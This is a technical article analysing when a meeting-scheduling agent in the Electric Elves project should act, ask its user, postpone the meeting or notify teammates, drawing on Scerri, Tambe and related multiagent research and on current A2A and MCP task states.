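Scerri and colleagues conclude from their formula that a delay is most useful when the user is neither very quick nor very slow to answer, and this still holds after the correction. The table changes only the average answer time in the worked example and uses the best timings in each row.

| Average answer time | Silent when the agent would postpone | HA | HDHA |
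|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.03% | 9.67 | 9.67 |
| 5 minutes | 10% | 8.86 | 9.09 |
| 10 minutes | 44% | 6.62 | 7.66 |
| 15 minutes | 66% | 5.04 | 6.26 |
| 30 minutes | 91% | 3.04 | 3.61 |
| 60 minutes | 100% | 2.12 | 1.66 |

If a user takes two minutes on average to answer, they will almost always do so before a delay is worthwhile. The agent would postpone in about one case in 3,600, so the option to postpone has almost no value.

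If the user takes an hour to answer on average, the agent would have to postpone as soon as it asked. The extra time raises the chance that the user decides from about 10 percent to 30 percent, a gain worth 1.5 after accounting for the additional waiting. This is less than the penalty of 2 for postponing, so HDHA is worth less than HA. It is also worth less than deciding at once. With this penalty, postponing is no longer worthwhile once the average answer time exceeds about 44 minutes.

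The gain is largest, at about 1.2, when the average answer time is close to the length of the delay. In that case, enough users have not yet answered for the delay to be needed, and enough of them answer during the delay for it to help.

An agent can easily overestimate how quickly a user will answer, for example if she has left her desk. Suppose it plans for an average response time of ten minutes when the true average is an hour. The plan to take over at 15 minutes is then worth about 0.4 and the plan with the delay about −0.2, while deciding at once would have been worth 1.8. Scerri and colleagues point out that more elaborate strategies lose less as conditions worsen, but they compare them with H, which does very badly when answers are slow. In this example, a delay does not protect against a wrong estimate, because the team loses value by delaying and then waits longer for an answer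 that usually does not come.

### What the Electric Elves numbers show

Scerri and colleagues calculated the same kind of values for Friday's decisions about meetings. They considered a small meeting in which the user took an active part and a large one in which she mostly listened. The user could be in her office, away from the department, or at the meeting location. In their shorter notation, they write the delay strategy as HDA.

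| Meeting and location | A | HA | HDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in her office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Small, at the meeting location | 14.8 | 39.2 | 39.1 |
| Large, in her office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |
| Large, at the meeting location | 14.5 | 25.1 | 23.5 |

The value of waiting indefinitely ranged from −277 to about −2 × 10^17, so it was never a viable option. The second figure again comes from the exponential curve.

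HDA beat HA in only one of the six situations, and by only 0.15. It came close to HA in two others and did clearly worse when the user was away from the department. For the large meeting she was missing, asking her was no better than deciding at once. On these figures, the main improvement over Friday's early behavior came from choosing a good time to take over, and postponing after asking added very little.

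Friday nevertheless postponed often. In four of the six situations, its actual policy, which the group computed with a more detailed model, was to delay twice before asking the user. In the simple model the user stays where she is, but in the detailed one she may move around. Postponing first gave Friday time to find out whether she was on her way, and the formulas above don't include the value of that information.

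### When the cost of waiting is a straight line

In the worked example, a delay helps largely because it moves the team back to a flatter part of the cost curve. If the cost grew at a constant rate, the delay would save nothing.

A meeting's cost curve bends at the start time, even if the loss grows steadily afterwards, because nobody waits in the room before then. In the earlier example with eight colleagues, the user's decision is worth 20 person-minutes more than Friday's. At two o'clock she has not replied, and her answers take ten minutes on average. Waiting for her would take an expected 80 person-minutes of the eight colleagues' time, so Friday should not make them wait. If Friday moves the meeting to a quarter past two, they stay at their desks, and there is a 78 percent chance that she answers before the new start. The delay is therefore worth 0.78 × 20, or just under 16 person-minutes.

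That comes to about two minutes per colleague, and a fifteen-minute change to someone's afternoon could easily be a bigger burden. With forty colleagues, the gap in quality and the number of people affected both grow fivefold, so the limit is still two minutes each. Under a straight-line cost, a large meeting is no better a reason to postpone than a small one. Postponing becomes attractive if Friday's mistakes would waste more than ten minutes of each colleague's time, for example because a wrong cancellation would waste a trip across town.

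### Which option wins

In the worked example, where answers take ten minutes on average, the same formulas imply that the agent should decide at once if the human's decision would be better than its own by less than 0.4. If the difference is between 0.4 and about 3.1, the agent should ask and take over if necessary. Above that, it should also postpone the activity, assuming a penalty of 2 for postponing. The numbers are specific to this example, but the order of the three options is typical when the loss from waiting grows at an increasing rate.

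Postponing is the best option when the user's decision is much better than the agent's, the harm from waiting is about to rise steeply, the user has a good chance of answering within the time gained, and postponing itself does little harm. How long the delay should be, and whether to repeat it, depends on how quickly the harm from postponing grows with each delay.

Asking with a time limit is the best strategy when the harm from waiting grows at an increasing rate but a delay is too disruptive or too unlikely to produce an answer. These conditions held in most of the Electric Elves situations. To see how common such cases were elsewhere, Scerri and colleagues generated random problems with 3 to 25 possible deciders, one of whom could always decide instantly but less well than the others. When waiting did little harm, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the best decider and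 leave it with them. When the harm grew quickly, the best strategy was usually to give the best decider a short chance and then take over. Longer strategies were the best choice mostly at rates in between. The best strategy had more than one transfer of control in about 70 percent of the problems, although that share depends on the ranges from which they drew the random numbers.

Waiting indefinitely is best when delay does little harm or the harm soon levels off, provided that a long silence does not mean the user has gone. The article takes an example from human control of robots, where Michael Goodrich and colleagues had measured how four control systems performed when the operator neglected the robot. As neglect increased, performance fell more in the less autonomous systems. The 2002 model produces curves of the same shape, but this is weak evidence for it because Scerri and colleagues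 chose its inputs themselves and compared only the shapes.

Acting at once is best when the agent's decision is nearly as good as the user's, or when the user is very unlikely to answer in time. In the worked example, with a gap of 8 between the two decisions, the average answer time would have to exceed 200 minutes for acting at once to be better than asking. The threshold is lower in practice because the formulas include no penalty for interrupting the user. When answers take an hour, asking is worth only 0.32 more than deciding at once, so even a small penalty would reverse the choice.

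The inputs can also change while the agent is working. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model that can pass questions to human experts, and assumes that the experts can handle only so many at a time. The disadvantage of passing a question to them therefore depends on how busy they are at that moment. The system learns how accurate the model is at each level of its stated confidence, and an agent could use this to estimate the gap in quality separately for each decision.

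The four strategies also leave out an option that many current agents have, which is to act immediately and let the user reverse the decision later. Scerri and colleagues left this for future work, and *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* lists reversibility among the things such models need to account for. In the model, a decision that is easy to undo raises QA, since a mistake harms the team only until it is corrected. An agent choosing a draft agenda could therefore act without asking, even if its user would choose better. Telling eight people that a meeting is off is much harder to undo, because some of them may have made other plans before the user corrects the mistake.

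## How long to delay, when, and how many times

One Friday agent in Electric Elves postponed the same meeting almost fifty times, by five minutes each time, for a total delay of about four hours. Scerri and colleagues report that the agent was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but that the rule did not account for the nuisance to the other participants. The agent's decision tree recommended a five-minute delay in certain circumstances, and these had presumably changed little five minutes later, so it recommended another delay.

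Each of those delays may have been reasonable on its own, since five more minutes disturbs people only a little and might have been enough. Scerri and colleagues conclude that Friday needed to plan ahead, so it could replace a series of delays with one change that was less disruptive overall. The agent therefore has to choose the timing, length and number of delays together.

### When to postpone

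In the worked example, the user takes ten minutes on average to answer, and the best time to make a 15-minute delay with a penalty of 2 is after 8.3 minutes without an answer.

The agent holds off on delaying the activity because the user may answer first, which would spare the team the penalty for a delay. With a one-in-ten chance of an answer each minute, holding off for a minute saves an expected 0.2, a tenth of that penalty. Until the agent delays the activity, however, the team's loss from waiting rises faster than it would after a delay. The extra loss is only 0.038 per minute at the start, but it grows with the loss from waiting and reaches 0.2 per minute at 8.3 minutes, after which holding off loses more than it saves.

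By the same comparison, the best time to postpone is 5 × ln(c/0.38) minutes after asking, where c is the penalty for postponing. If c is below 0.38, the agent should postpone at once.

| Price of a 15-minute delay | Best moment to postpone | Chance the delay is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 or less | at once | 100% |
| 1 | 4.8 minutes | 62% |
| 2 | 8.3 minutes | 44% |
| 4 | 11.8 minutes | 31% |
| 5.1 | 13.0 minutes | 27% |

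An agent should move a small informal meeting almost as soon as it asks the user, but give the user a good chance to answer before it moves a lecture.

The table assumes that postponing causes the same disruption however long the agent waits, but in practice the disruption grows as the start approaches. If it grows by 10 percent a minute, the increase cancels the benefit of a one-in-ten chance that the user answers in that minute, and the agent should postpone at once. For a user who takes an hour on average to answer, growth of 1.7 percent a minute is enough. The agent therefore has little reason to wait when the user is out of the office, and should either postpone early or not at all.

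### How long a delay should be

A longer delay gives the user more time and moves the team further back down the cost curve, so it is worthwhile at a higher cost. The next table shows the highest cost at which a single delay still does better than asking and then taking over, and the best timings for each length of delay.

| Length of the delay | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.96 |
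| 10 minutes | 3.70 |
| 15 minutes | 5.08 |
| 30 minutes | 7.24 |
| 60 minutes | 7.96 |

The limit never exceeds 8, the difference in quality between the user's decision and the agent's. If the penalty for postponing is close to 8, the agent would postpone only when it would otherwise take over, and the most it can gain then is the user's decision in place of its own.

If each delay carries a penalty of 2, a 15-minute delay raises the expected utility from 6.62 to 7.66, while a five-minute delay lowers it slightly, to 6.61. Adding more five-minute delays does not help, because each one is worthwhile only if its penalty is below 1.96. Much of the disruption from moving a meeting is the same whatever the length of the delay, since people have to read the notice, check their calendars and perhaps warn someone else. If that fixed disruption is large, a short delay gains too little time to justify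 it.

If the penalty for a delay were strictly proportional to its length, short delays would be better. Three five-minute delays with a penalty of 0.67 each have the same total penalty as one 15-minute delay with a penalty of 2, but the team incurs the second and third penalties only if the user still hasn't responded. The expected utility is 7.78 for the three short delays and 7.66 for the single long one. The advantage disappears once the penalty for a five-minute delay exceeds about 0.77, which is less than two-fifths of the penalty for the long one. The version of Friday that replaced the decision trees chose one large delay over many small ones because the single delay had the higher expected utility.

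Designers can choose a round length that fits easily into people's calendars and lose almost nothing compared with the best length. Suppose the penalty for a delay is 1 plus another 1 for every 15 minutes, so that the penalty for a 15-minute delay is still 2. The best single delay is then about 26 minutes, but any length from 20 to 30 minutes scores within 0.05 of it.

### How many delays

After a first 15-minute delay, the agent can consider another. In the worked example, each further delay is worthwhile as long as its own penalty is below 5.1, the same limit as for the first. If three delays would carry penalties of 2, 4 and 8, the agent should plan for two. It would postpone at 8.3 minutes. If the user had still not answered, it would postpone again at about 27 minutes and then take over at 45 minutes.

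The second delay adds 0.07 to the value of the plan because the agent has only a 7 percent chance of needing it. If the agent does need it, the delay is still worth making.

If the penalty for moving the meeting stays at 2 however often it moves, the agent would postpone at 8.3, 23.3, 38.3 minutes and so on, and never take over. This follows from the assumption that the user's response time is memoryless. Fifteen minutes after a delay, the penalty for waiting is growing as fast as it was just before that delay, the user is as likely to answer in the next minute, and the penalty for moving the meeting is the same, so if the last delay was justified, the next one is too.

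A Friday agent with a positive but constant penalty for each delay could also have moved its meeting fifty times. In this model, for example, a five-minute delay is worth making at a penalty of 1.5, and so is every later one.

Repeated delays eventually stop being worthwhile when response times are heavy-tailed, meaning that the longer the human has been silent, the less likely an answer is in the next minute. The table gives the expected utility of the best plan for each number of 15-minute delays. The last column uses the heavy-tailed curve from earlier, in which the chance of no answer within t minutes is 10/(10 + t).

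| Number of delays | Prices 2, 4 and 8, memoryless | Constant price of 2, memoryless | Constant price of 2, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.62 | 6.62 | 5.04 |
| 1 | 7.66 | 7.66 | 5.44 |
| 2 | 7.73 | 7.89 | 5.46 |
| 3 | 7.69 | 7.94 | 5.37 |

In all three columns, most of the benefit comes from the first delay. With heavy-tailed answers, a second delay adds almost nothing and a third does harm, even though the penalty for delaying has not risen. Even where endless delays are best, they are worth 7.96 in total, only 0.3 more than a single delay.

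### No fixed number is right everywhere

Scerri and colleagues state in their third lemma that, for every number K, there is some combination of wait costs, answer times and decision qualities for which the best strategy contains exactly K delays. A designer therefore cannot choose one number of delays for all applications.

In their informal argument, the price of a delay depends on how many delays came before it, as it does with meetings. If the price stays below the limit for the first K delays and rises above it afterwards, the best number of delays is K. They add that a delay also slows the growth of the wait cost, which makes a second delay less useful even at a constant price. That is true if the second delay immediately follows the first, but in the worked example the agent can hold off for another 15 minutes, until the wait cost is growing quickly again. Once the deadline has passed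 and the wait cost has stopped growing, a delay has no value in the model.

The article's test for whether the Kth delay is worthwhile is too strict to use as printed. It counts the wait cost saved if the user answers between the delay and the takeover, but omits what the team saves if she does not answer and the agent takes over. It also keeps the takeover time fixed and compares the result with the delay's full cost, although the team incurs that cost only if the user has not yet answered. If the agent postpones at 8.3 minutes and takes over at 15, the printed test puts the highest acceptable cost of the delay at 0.20, but the correct limit is 5.1.

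The experiment with random groups of 3 to 25 deciders gives some idea of how many steps the best strategies generally have, where both transfers of control and delays count as steps. Scerri and colleagues also drew the length of a delay and the penalty for it at random for each group.

One or two steps were usually enough when the wait cost grew very slowly or very quickly. At rates in between, the best strategies often contained several transfers and delays, though even the longest usually had fewer than eight steps.

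The experiment shows that long plans are sometimes best, but it is a poor guide to how many delays a particular team needs, because the article does not give the ranges from which the delays' sizes and costs came, and those matter a great deal. If the wait cost in the worked example doubles every 1.4 minutes instead of every 3.5, asking and taking over is worth only 2.2, while postponing by 15 minutes at once, asking, and taking over after 17 minutes is worth 5.7. The faster rise makes the longer plan much better here because the delay is long compared with the doubling time.

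### Limits on repeated delays

Electric Elves relied on penalties that rose with each delay, a cap on delays, and a planned takeover, each of which makes up for a weakness in the others.

Increasing the penalty for each successive delay stops the series at a sensible point if the designer's other estimates are about right. When Scerri et al. raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, Friday's policy included more delays, but only when the meeting had already moved twice. If the waiting penalty was high enough, even a third delay became worthwhile, despite the very large penalty it normally carries. An agent that badly overestimates the harm from waiting could therefore keep delaying despite any finite penalty.

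Friday's reward function limited each meeting to three delays by giving a fourth an infinite penalty, so no estimate of the other inputs could justify it. Friday sometimes planned to use all three. For a small meeting with the user in her office, its policy was to delay twice, ask, delay a third time and then decide.

Capping the number of 15-minute delays at three lowers the expected utility by less than 0.02, even with a constant price of 2 and memoryless response times, the case most favorable to endless delays. The same cap on five-minute delays would be more restrictive, since it gives the user only 15 minutes in total. Designers who allow short delays should also limit the total time by which the activity can move.

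The agent needs a plan for when it has no delays left, which neither a rising penalty nor a cap on delays provides. Without a planned takeover, it would go back to waiting indefinitely, as the first Friday did. In the example with three delays at a constant penalty, the agent should make the decision itself one hour after asking. The user will still be silent then in one case in 400 if response times are memoryless, but in one in seven with the heavy-tailed curve. With the heavy-tailed curve, the agent will regularly need its own decision, so it should have one ready.

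When the deadline cannot move, the agent has to work backwards from it. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008), in *RIAACT*, modeled a human commander and a team of agents who had to allocate fire engines before a fire spread. They assumed the human needed about three seconds to decide and the agents half a second. The best policy left the decision with the human until 3.6 seconds before the deadline, then transferred it to the agents. They computed this policy in continuous time because a policy that can change only at fixed intervals may miss the right moment. An agent that has used its last delay for a meeting has to make the same calculation, but in minutes.

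### Several agents delaying the same activity

The discussion so far has assumed one agent with one silent user, but a meeting may have several users, each with an agent that can move it. Suppose that each of eight attendees independently has a 10 percent chance of being absent and silent when the meeting is due. The chance that at least one agent will try to postpone is then 57 percent, and the chance that at least two will is 19 percent.

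If two agents each ask for a 15-minute delay without knowing about the other, the meeting may move by 30 minutes when 15 would have been enough, or the attendees may receive two notices with different times. Both agents will also have weighed the disruption of a first delay, though one of them was making the second.

A cap on delays can also fail when several agents can move the same meeting. Electric Elves counted how often a meeting had moved, whichever agent had moved it. If eight agents each kept their own count, with a cap of three, they could together move a meeting 24 times, or six hours in 15-minute steps, without any agent breaking the rule. Even a shared count can fail if two agents read it at the same moment and both see one delay left.

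Agents that do know about each other can err in the opposite direction. Scerri and colleagues left these interactions to future work but described two of them. If one agent is likely to postpone a meeting, another might wait for that instead of asking its own user. If an agent is about to take over but knows that another will keep waiting for its user, it might keep waiting too, since the team will be held up anyway. Both choices make sense for one agent, but if every agent expects another to postpone the meeting, it won't be postponed.

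Later work deals with related problems by making one action belong to the whole team, or by giving one agent charge of it:

- Schurr and colleagues have the agents share a single plan. When an agent finds that the human's decision conflicts with its own assessment, it starts a *joint commitment* to resolve the conflict, which means that the whole team takes on the task and any member who finds it finished or impossible tells the others. This prevents several agents from starting the same resolution separately.
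- Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004), in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, put the strategy into a mobile agent, a program that moves around the group and either gets a human's input or makes the decision itself. They tried it with many unmanned aircraft and a few humans.
- *Adjusting the Autonomy of Collections of Agents in Multiagent Systems* proposes a central coordinating agent. An agent that meets an unexpected event it cannot resolve asks for help, and the coordinator temporarily takes away other agents' autonomy to deal with it.

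None of these was designed for moving meetings, but each could be adapted. Under a joint commitment, an agent that wants to postpone would first make the delay a team action, so a second agent that also wanted to postpone would see that the delay was already under way. There is little evidence that this works. Schurr and colleagues ran simulations with six agents and a simulated human, and tested whether resolving disagreements saved more buildings than always accepting or always rejecting the human's decision. They did not measure how many duplicate actions the joint commitments prevented.

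For meetings, a single coordinator is probably the simplest choice. Each agent would tell it how long its user is likely to need, and it would make one delay for all of them. That delay has to be longer than it would be for any one user. If two silent users each take ten minutes on average to answer, each has a 78 percent chance of answering within 15 minutes, but the chance that both will is only 60 percent. Raising that to 78 percent takes a delay of about 21 minutes. One 21-minute delay is still better than two 15-minute delays, which would disrupt everyone twice and take longer.

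A coordinator can also fail or lose contact, and then no agent can postpone anything. Each agent should therefore still have its own takeover time, so that it can at least decide whether its user will attend.

### When a delay settles the question

Some delays meant to keep a decision open have the same effect as a cancellation. This was probably true of the fifty short delays, since a meeting moved from two o'clock until after six is unlikely to take place that day, even though nobody decided to cancel it and no single delay looked like a cancellation.

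Postponing a meeting to give the user time to decide can itself settle part of the decision. When Scerri and colleagues turn their model into a working policy, they describe the decision as whether to let the other attendees wait for the user or to begin without her. An agent that moves the meeting back fifteen minutes may appear to leave this open, but it has chosen to wait for that long, even if the attendees can spend the time at their desks. That is the wrong choice if the user is a minor participant whom nobody would have waited for.

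A delay also signals to the team that the user is late, even if she is on time. Some Electric Elves users began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and moved the meeting.

Other delays remove options without anyone noticing. If a team has to decide by five o'clock whether to accept a supplier's offer, and an agent moves the call to half past five because its user has not answered, the agent has in effect rejected the offer. Likewise, if a new time suits the absent user but two people whose approval the team needs are busy then, the team will meet but be unable to decide anything.

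Before postponing, the agent should list the outcomes that are possible now and check which will still be possible afterwards, and at what loss to the team. If every outcome remains possible, the only loss from the delay is the disruption. If the delay also makes later decisions less valuable, the agent should add that loss to the disruption. In the worked example, the disruption is a loss of 2 and the delay is worthwhile up to a total loss of 5.1, so it is no longer worthwhile if it also lowers the value of whatever the user or the agent later decides by more than 3.1.

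If a delay would rule out an outcome, the agent should delay only if it would be willing to rule out that outcome without asking. For example, if a supplier's offer expires at five o'clock, an agent that would not reject the offer without asking should not move the call about it past five.

Users can block some of these delays in advance, as some did when they barred their agents from moving meetings into the lunch hour. Such rules cover only foreseen cases. In other cases, the agent can sometimes ask colleagues to keep both the old and the new time free until a stated deadline. This is more trouble for them than keeping one time free, but the meeting can still start as planned if the user answers soon.

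## Telling teammates about the delay

An agent can also help its teammates without rescheduling the activity, by telling them that it is still waiting for its user. When the first Fridays waited for absent users, the other attendees stood in the meeting room because nobody had told them that the decision was still pending. With the meeting still scheduled for two o'clock, a message would have let them stay at their desks until a decision came, start on an item that did not need the missing person, or agree to give up at a quarter past two.

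In the worked example, suppose a notice halves the team's loss from waiting because teammates can use half of the time for something else. Asking the user and then taking over is worth 7.57 instead of 6.62, and the agent can wait about 18 minutes for an answer instead of 15. A 15-minute delay with a penalty of 2 is worth slightly more, at 7.66, and the agent still has to subtract the penalty for sending the notice from the 7.57. Sending the notice and also postponing if necessary is worth 8.30. The delay adds only 0.73 in that case, compared with 1.04 without the notice, so an agent that keeps its teammates informed has less reason to postpone.

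If the teammates have nothing else to do in the meantime, a notice only helps them decide when to give up.

### What team members owe each other

Friday's behavior towards the other Fridays came from STEAM (a Shell for TEAMwork), a general model of teamwork that Tambe described in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997). He built it for simulated helicopter pilots in a military training system and for simulated soccer players. STEAM uses the joint intentions theory of Cohen and Levesque, who contrasted ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate through signs and signals, with a convoy, where drivers share a goal and cooperate to reach it.

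Under this theory, a team has a *joint commitment* to an activity if three conditions hold:

- All the members believe that the activity is not yet complete.
- They all want it completed, and they know this about each other.
- Each keeps it as a goal until the whole team knows that it is finished, impossible or pointless. A member who discovers one of these things privately may stop working on the activity, but must then make the discovery known to everyone.

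The last condition means that nobody can drop the activity without telling the team. Before STEAM, Tambe's pilots followed coordination plans that the developers had written for particular situations, and the plans failed in unforeseen ways. In one exercise, the commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. In another, a pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, so the company planned a long detour to avoid it.

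The duty to inform would have prevented both failures, but it would not have helped when a company's only scout flew ahead and crashed into a hillside. The others waited indefinitely at a holding area for its report, because the only pilot that knew about the crash could not send a message. STEAM dealt with this by having pilots monitor whether their teammates could still perform their roles, so the company would conclude that the mission had failed and fly home.

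A Friday that loses its connection while waiting for its user is in the same position as the scout. Its notice should therefore say when the others should stop waiting, even if they hear nothing more.

STEAM also has a procedure for starting an activity together. The team leader broadcasts a request, each member confirms in turn, and the leader repeats the request if some replies don't arrive in time. A delayed meeting needs something similar. If only three of five colleagues learn that it has moved to 2:15, the other two will be left waiting, which the delay was supposed to prevent. Repeating a message helps, but Tambe left the general problem of reaching agreement over unreliable channels to future work.

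### When a message is worth sending

Telling everyone everything would satisfy the commitment, but messages use up time and attention, and in hostile territory they can put a team at risk. A STEAM agent therefore compares the cost of a message with the harm that it is likely to prevent. The rule for announcing that a joint activity is over uses three quantities:

- τ is the probability that the teammates do not already know.
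- Cmt is the cost of miscoordinated termination, which is what the team loses if some members learn that the activity is over later than others.
- Cc is the cost of the message to the team.

If ending the activity together is worth B, sending the message is worth B − Cc and saying nothing is worth B − τ × Cmt. The agent should send it if

τ × Cmt > Cc

For example, pilots flying in good visibility do not announce that they have reached a point on their route, because the others can probably see this and would lose little by missing it. They do report enemy tanks, even though the others can probably see those too, because missing them would do great harm.

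Tambe's agents used only low, medium and high values for these quantities. The designers supplied the costs, and each agent estimated τ by assuming that teammates in the same place could see what it saw. That assumption does not suit Friday because colleagues cannot see its messages to its user, so τ is usually close to 1.

Friday also does not know what its user's silence means, since she may still arrive on time. Tambe extended the rule for uncertain events by adding δ, the probability that the event really does end the activity, and Cn, the nuisance to the team if it does not. The agent should then send the message if

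δ × τ × Cmt > Cc + (1 − δ) × Cn

If δ is low and a false alarm would be a serious nuisance, the agent can report only a *threat* to the activity. In Tambe's model, this weaker message causes no nuisance but benefits the team less.

Suppose a meeting with five colleagues is due at two o'clock, and at ten to two the user has not answered. Assume the following values:

- In the past, she has missed the start in 40 percent of such cases, so δ is 0.4.
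- The colleagues probably do not know that she is silent, so τ is 0.9.
- If she is missing and they do not know, all five wait for ten minutes, so Cmt is 50 person-minutes.
- Each colleague needs half a minute to read a message, so Cc is 2.5.
- If Friday announces a late start and she arrives on time, the team loses 30 person-minutes, so Cn is 30.

The firm announcement has an expected benefit of 0.4 × 0.9 × 50, or 18 person-minutes, and an expected cost of 2.5 + 0.6 × 30, or 20.5 person-minutes, so Friday should not send it. It could instead send a tentative notice, such as "No answer yet; you will hear by ten past". Some colleagues would go to the room anyway. If that makes the notice worth 10 person-minutes less than a firm announcement that turns out to be right, it still gains the team 18 − 2.5 − 10, or 5.5 person-minutes.

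The table gives the gain over saying nothing, in person-minutes, as the chance that she will be missing changes.

| Chance that the user will be missing | Firm announcement | Tentative notice |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −17.5 | −3.5 |
| 40% | −2.5 | 5.5 |
| 60% | 12.5 | 14.5 |
| 80% | 27.5 | 23.5 |

With these numbers, Friday should say nothing if the chance is below about 28 percent, send the tentative notice if it is between 28 and 67 percent, and announce a late start if it is higher. The thresholds would be about the same for fifty colleagues, because all the losses grow roughly in proportion to the number of people.

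### Needless messages

Once Friday has told the colleagues that its user has not answered, τ drops to almost zero, so repeating the message is not worthwhile until something changes. If Friday sent the same update every five minutes for an hour, the five colleagues would spend 30 person-minutes reading it, as much time as they would lose to a false alarm. The loss could be greater, because people who receive many messages with no news may overlook one that matters. STEAM's rule applies to each message separately and does not count this effect.

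Tambe compared three versions of a helicopter team that used the same cost estimates. The "balanced" team followed STEAM's rule, the "cautious" team always communicated, and the "reckless" team sent a message only if the harm from not knowing would be high. With four pilots, the balanced and cautious teams completed the mission under all six sets of conditions he tried, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six pilots, the cautious team's simulation could no longer run in real time on the single workstation each team had.

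Under normal conditions, the reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position because nobody sent a message of medium importance. In a different mission, where helicopters escorted transports, it succeeded with one or two messages, and Tambe took this as a sign that the balanced team could send fewer. When he made the transports arrive late at the meeting point, the balanced team adapted and the reckless team did not. So a team that rarely communicates can look efficient until someone is late. Tambe tested only a handful of scenarios, and he counted messages and completed missions but did not measure how much each team lost.

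### Whether a delay falls under the commitment

Joint intentions theory requires agents to tell their teammates when an activity is finished, impossible or pointless. A late attendee does not make a meeting any of these, so the theory does not clearly require anyone to mention the delay.

Whether an agent must tell its teammates about a delay depends on how the designer describes the activity. If the team has committed to meeting at two o'clock, a delay makes that impossible, and any member who knows about it must tell the others. A delay creates no such duty if the team has committed only to holding the meeting. In STEAM, the designer lists the conditions that end each team activity and can add new ones. When military experts wanted the helicopters to go around enemy vehicles instead of flying over them, the developers added one condition to the activity of following the flight plan. After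 that, any pilot that saw enemy vehicles told the rest of the team. A designer could likewise add a condition for when a member will be late.

Grosz and Kraus's SharedPlans theory covers delays more directly. Its team members intend that the team's action succeed, so they tell each other whatever will help, even if nothing has ended. Tambe thought that agents would need too much reasoning to work out what to say from first principles, so he borrowed a simpler version in which the designer declares what information the next activity needs and the agent includes it in its message. For example, a pilot that reports a tank adds its position and direction so that the others can avoid it. A notice about a postponed meeting should likewise include the new time.

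Electric Elves used the narrower description of the activity, with the constraint that everyone attend at the currently scheduled time. A Friday that moved a meeting therefore changed what the team expected of every attendee, so it told the other Fridays. Scerri and colleagues count telling teammates about a delay as a coordination change in itself, because it gains time and inconveniences people.

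Friday could not send teammates a tentative notice. Its designers rewarded it for keeping the team informed, but it could do that only by making a decision or moving the meeting. It may therefore have postponed some meetings when a short message would have been enough.

### Testing the rule against the best possible one

STEAM's rule is simple enough to apply instantly, but Tambe's experiments did not establish how far it falls short of the best rule. Pynadath and Tambe investigated this in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2002) using a model called COM-MTDP, which specifies the possible states of the world, what each agent can observe, which messages it can send, and the reward the team shares. A program can use the model to calculate the expected reward from any communication rule.

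Pynadath and Tambe simulated two helicopters that had to cross enemy territory with a radar unit somewhere on the route. The escort could destroy the radar. The transport could avoid detection only by flying very low, at half speed, until it knew the radar was gone. After destroying the radar, the escort had to decide whether to tell the transport, which might notice on its own. Pynadath and Tambe varied the penalty for sending the message and the chance that the transport would notice, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 121 combinations.

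They then compared several rules with a *locally optimal* policy, which makes the best choice between telling and not telling at the moment the escort destroys the radar. The table gives the reward the team lost by following each rule instead.

| Rule | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always tell | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never tell | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, with a low Cmt | 0.063 | 0.587 |
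| STEAM, with a medium Cmt | 0.083 | 0.587 |

STEAM's average loss was about 40 to 50 percent of the fixed rules' loss, but it still did badly in some combinations. In any one combination, it either always sent the message or never did. The locally optimal policy also depended on how far the transport still had to fly, since even a heavily penalized message is worth sending when most of the route remains.

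With a medium Cmt, STEAM sent too many messages when communication cost was high and the transport was unlikely to notice the destruction. The test showed that this was a general tendency, although Tambe had seen one such case in 1997 and treated it as an exception. The averages give all 121 combinations equal weight, so they do not predict how much a real team would lose.

Friday would make a similar mistake if it assumed that leaving colleagues uninformed always does the same amount of harm. If it plans to decide by 2:10, a notice at 2:00 can save each colleague up to ten minutes. A notice at 2:08 can save at most two minutes, minus the time it takes to read.

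Pynadath and Tambe also searched for the best policy when the escort could send its message at any time. If the transport was likely to notice the destruction on its own, the best escort waited one step, checked whether the transport was still flying slowly, and told it only if it was. The search found this behavior without the researchers programming it. The resulting policy improved little on the locally optimal one, by 0.011 on average and 0.120 at most, and finding it always took more than 150 minutes, compared with less than five seconds for the locally optimal policy. In larger problems even the locally optimal policy may take too long to compute, so STEAM's rule can still be the practical choice.

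Friday could do something similar by checking whether colleagues had left their desks before it messaged them. Waiting a step to find out did little harm in the helicopter test, but in an office the colleagues might be at the meeting room door by then, and the notice would come too late. The model also assumes that messages arrive instantly and correctly, but some radio messages were lost in Tambe's own exercises.

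### What current protocols can express

Agents from different developers now exchange work through shared protocols, which have standard ways to record that a task is waiting for a person.

Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent give a task to another and follow its progress. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a task in version 1.0 is always in one of nine states. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page defines one of them, "input required", as an interrupted state in which the agent needs more input from a user before it can proceed. Another state is for missing credentials, and the documentation of AG2, a framework for building agents, also describes it as interrupted, not final.

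An agent uses the "input required" state mainly to request input from whoever assigned the task. In AG2's *Advanced* guide, an agent that needs input during a task sends its question to the agent that assigned the task, which can ask a person and return the reply. A third agent whose work depends on the result learns about the wait only if it is following the task. If Friday used this state while waiting for its own user, a colleague's agent might try to answer a question that only the user can answer.

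An agent that follows a task can also miss the end of the wait. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* reference describes a stream of updates that runs until the task reaches an interrupted or final state. The stream stops when the wait begins, so the agent has to check the task again to find out whether the person has answered.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data, introduced tasks as an experiment in November 2025. For a slow request, the server returns a record that the requester checks at intervals. MCP's TypeScript documentation lists the record's fields, which include a status that can be "input required", an optional message, the times of creation and last update, a suggested interval between checks, and a lifetime called *ttl*.

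The protocol's developers later moved tasks into a separate extension so that they could develop the feature with feedback from real use before returning it to the core protocol. The C# version requires the protocol version of 28 July 2026 or later, according to its documentation. The draft extension supports tasks only for tool calls. When a task needs input, the server includes its questions in its reply to the next check on the task.

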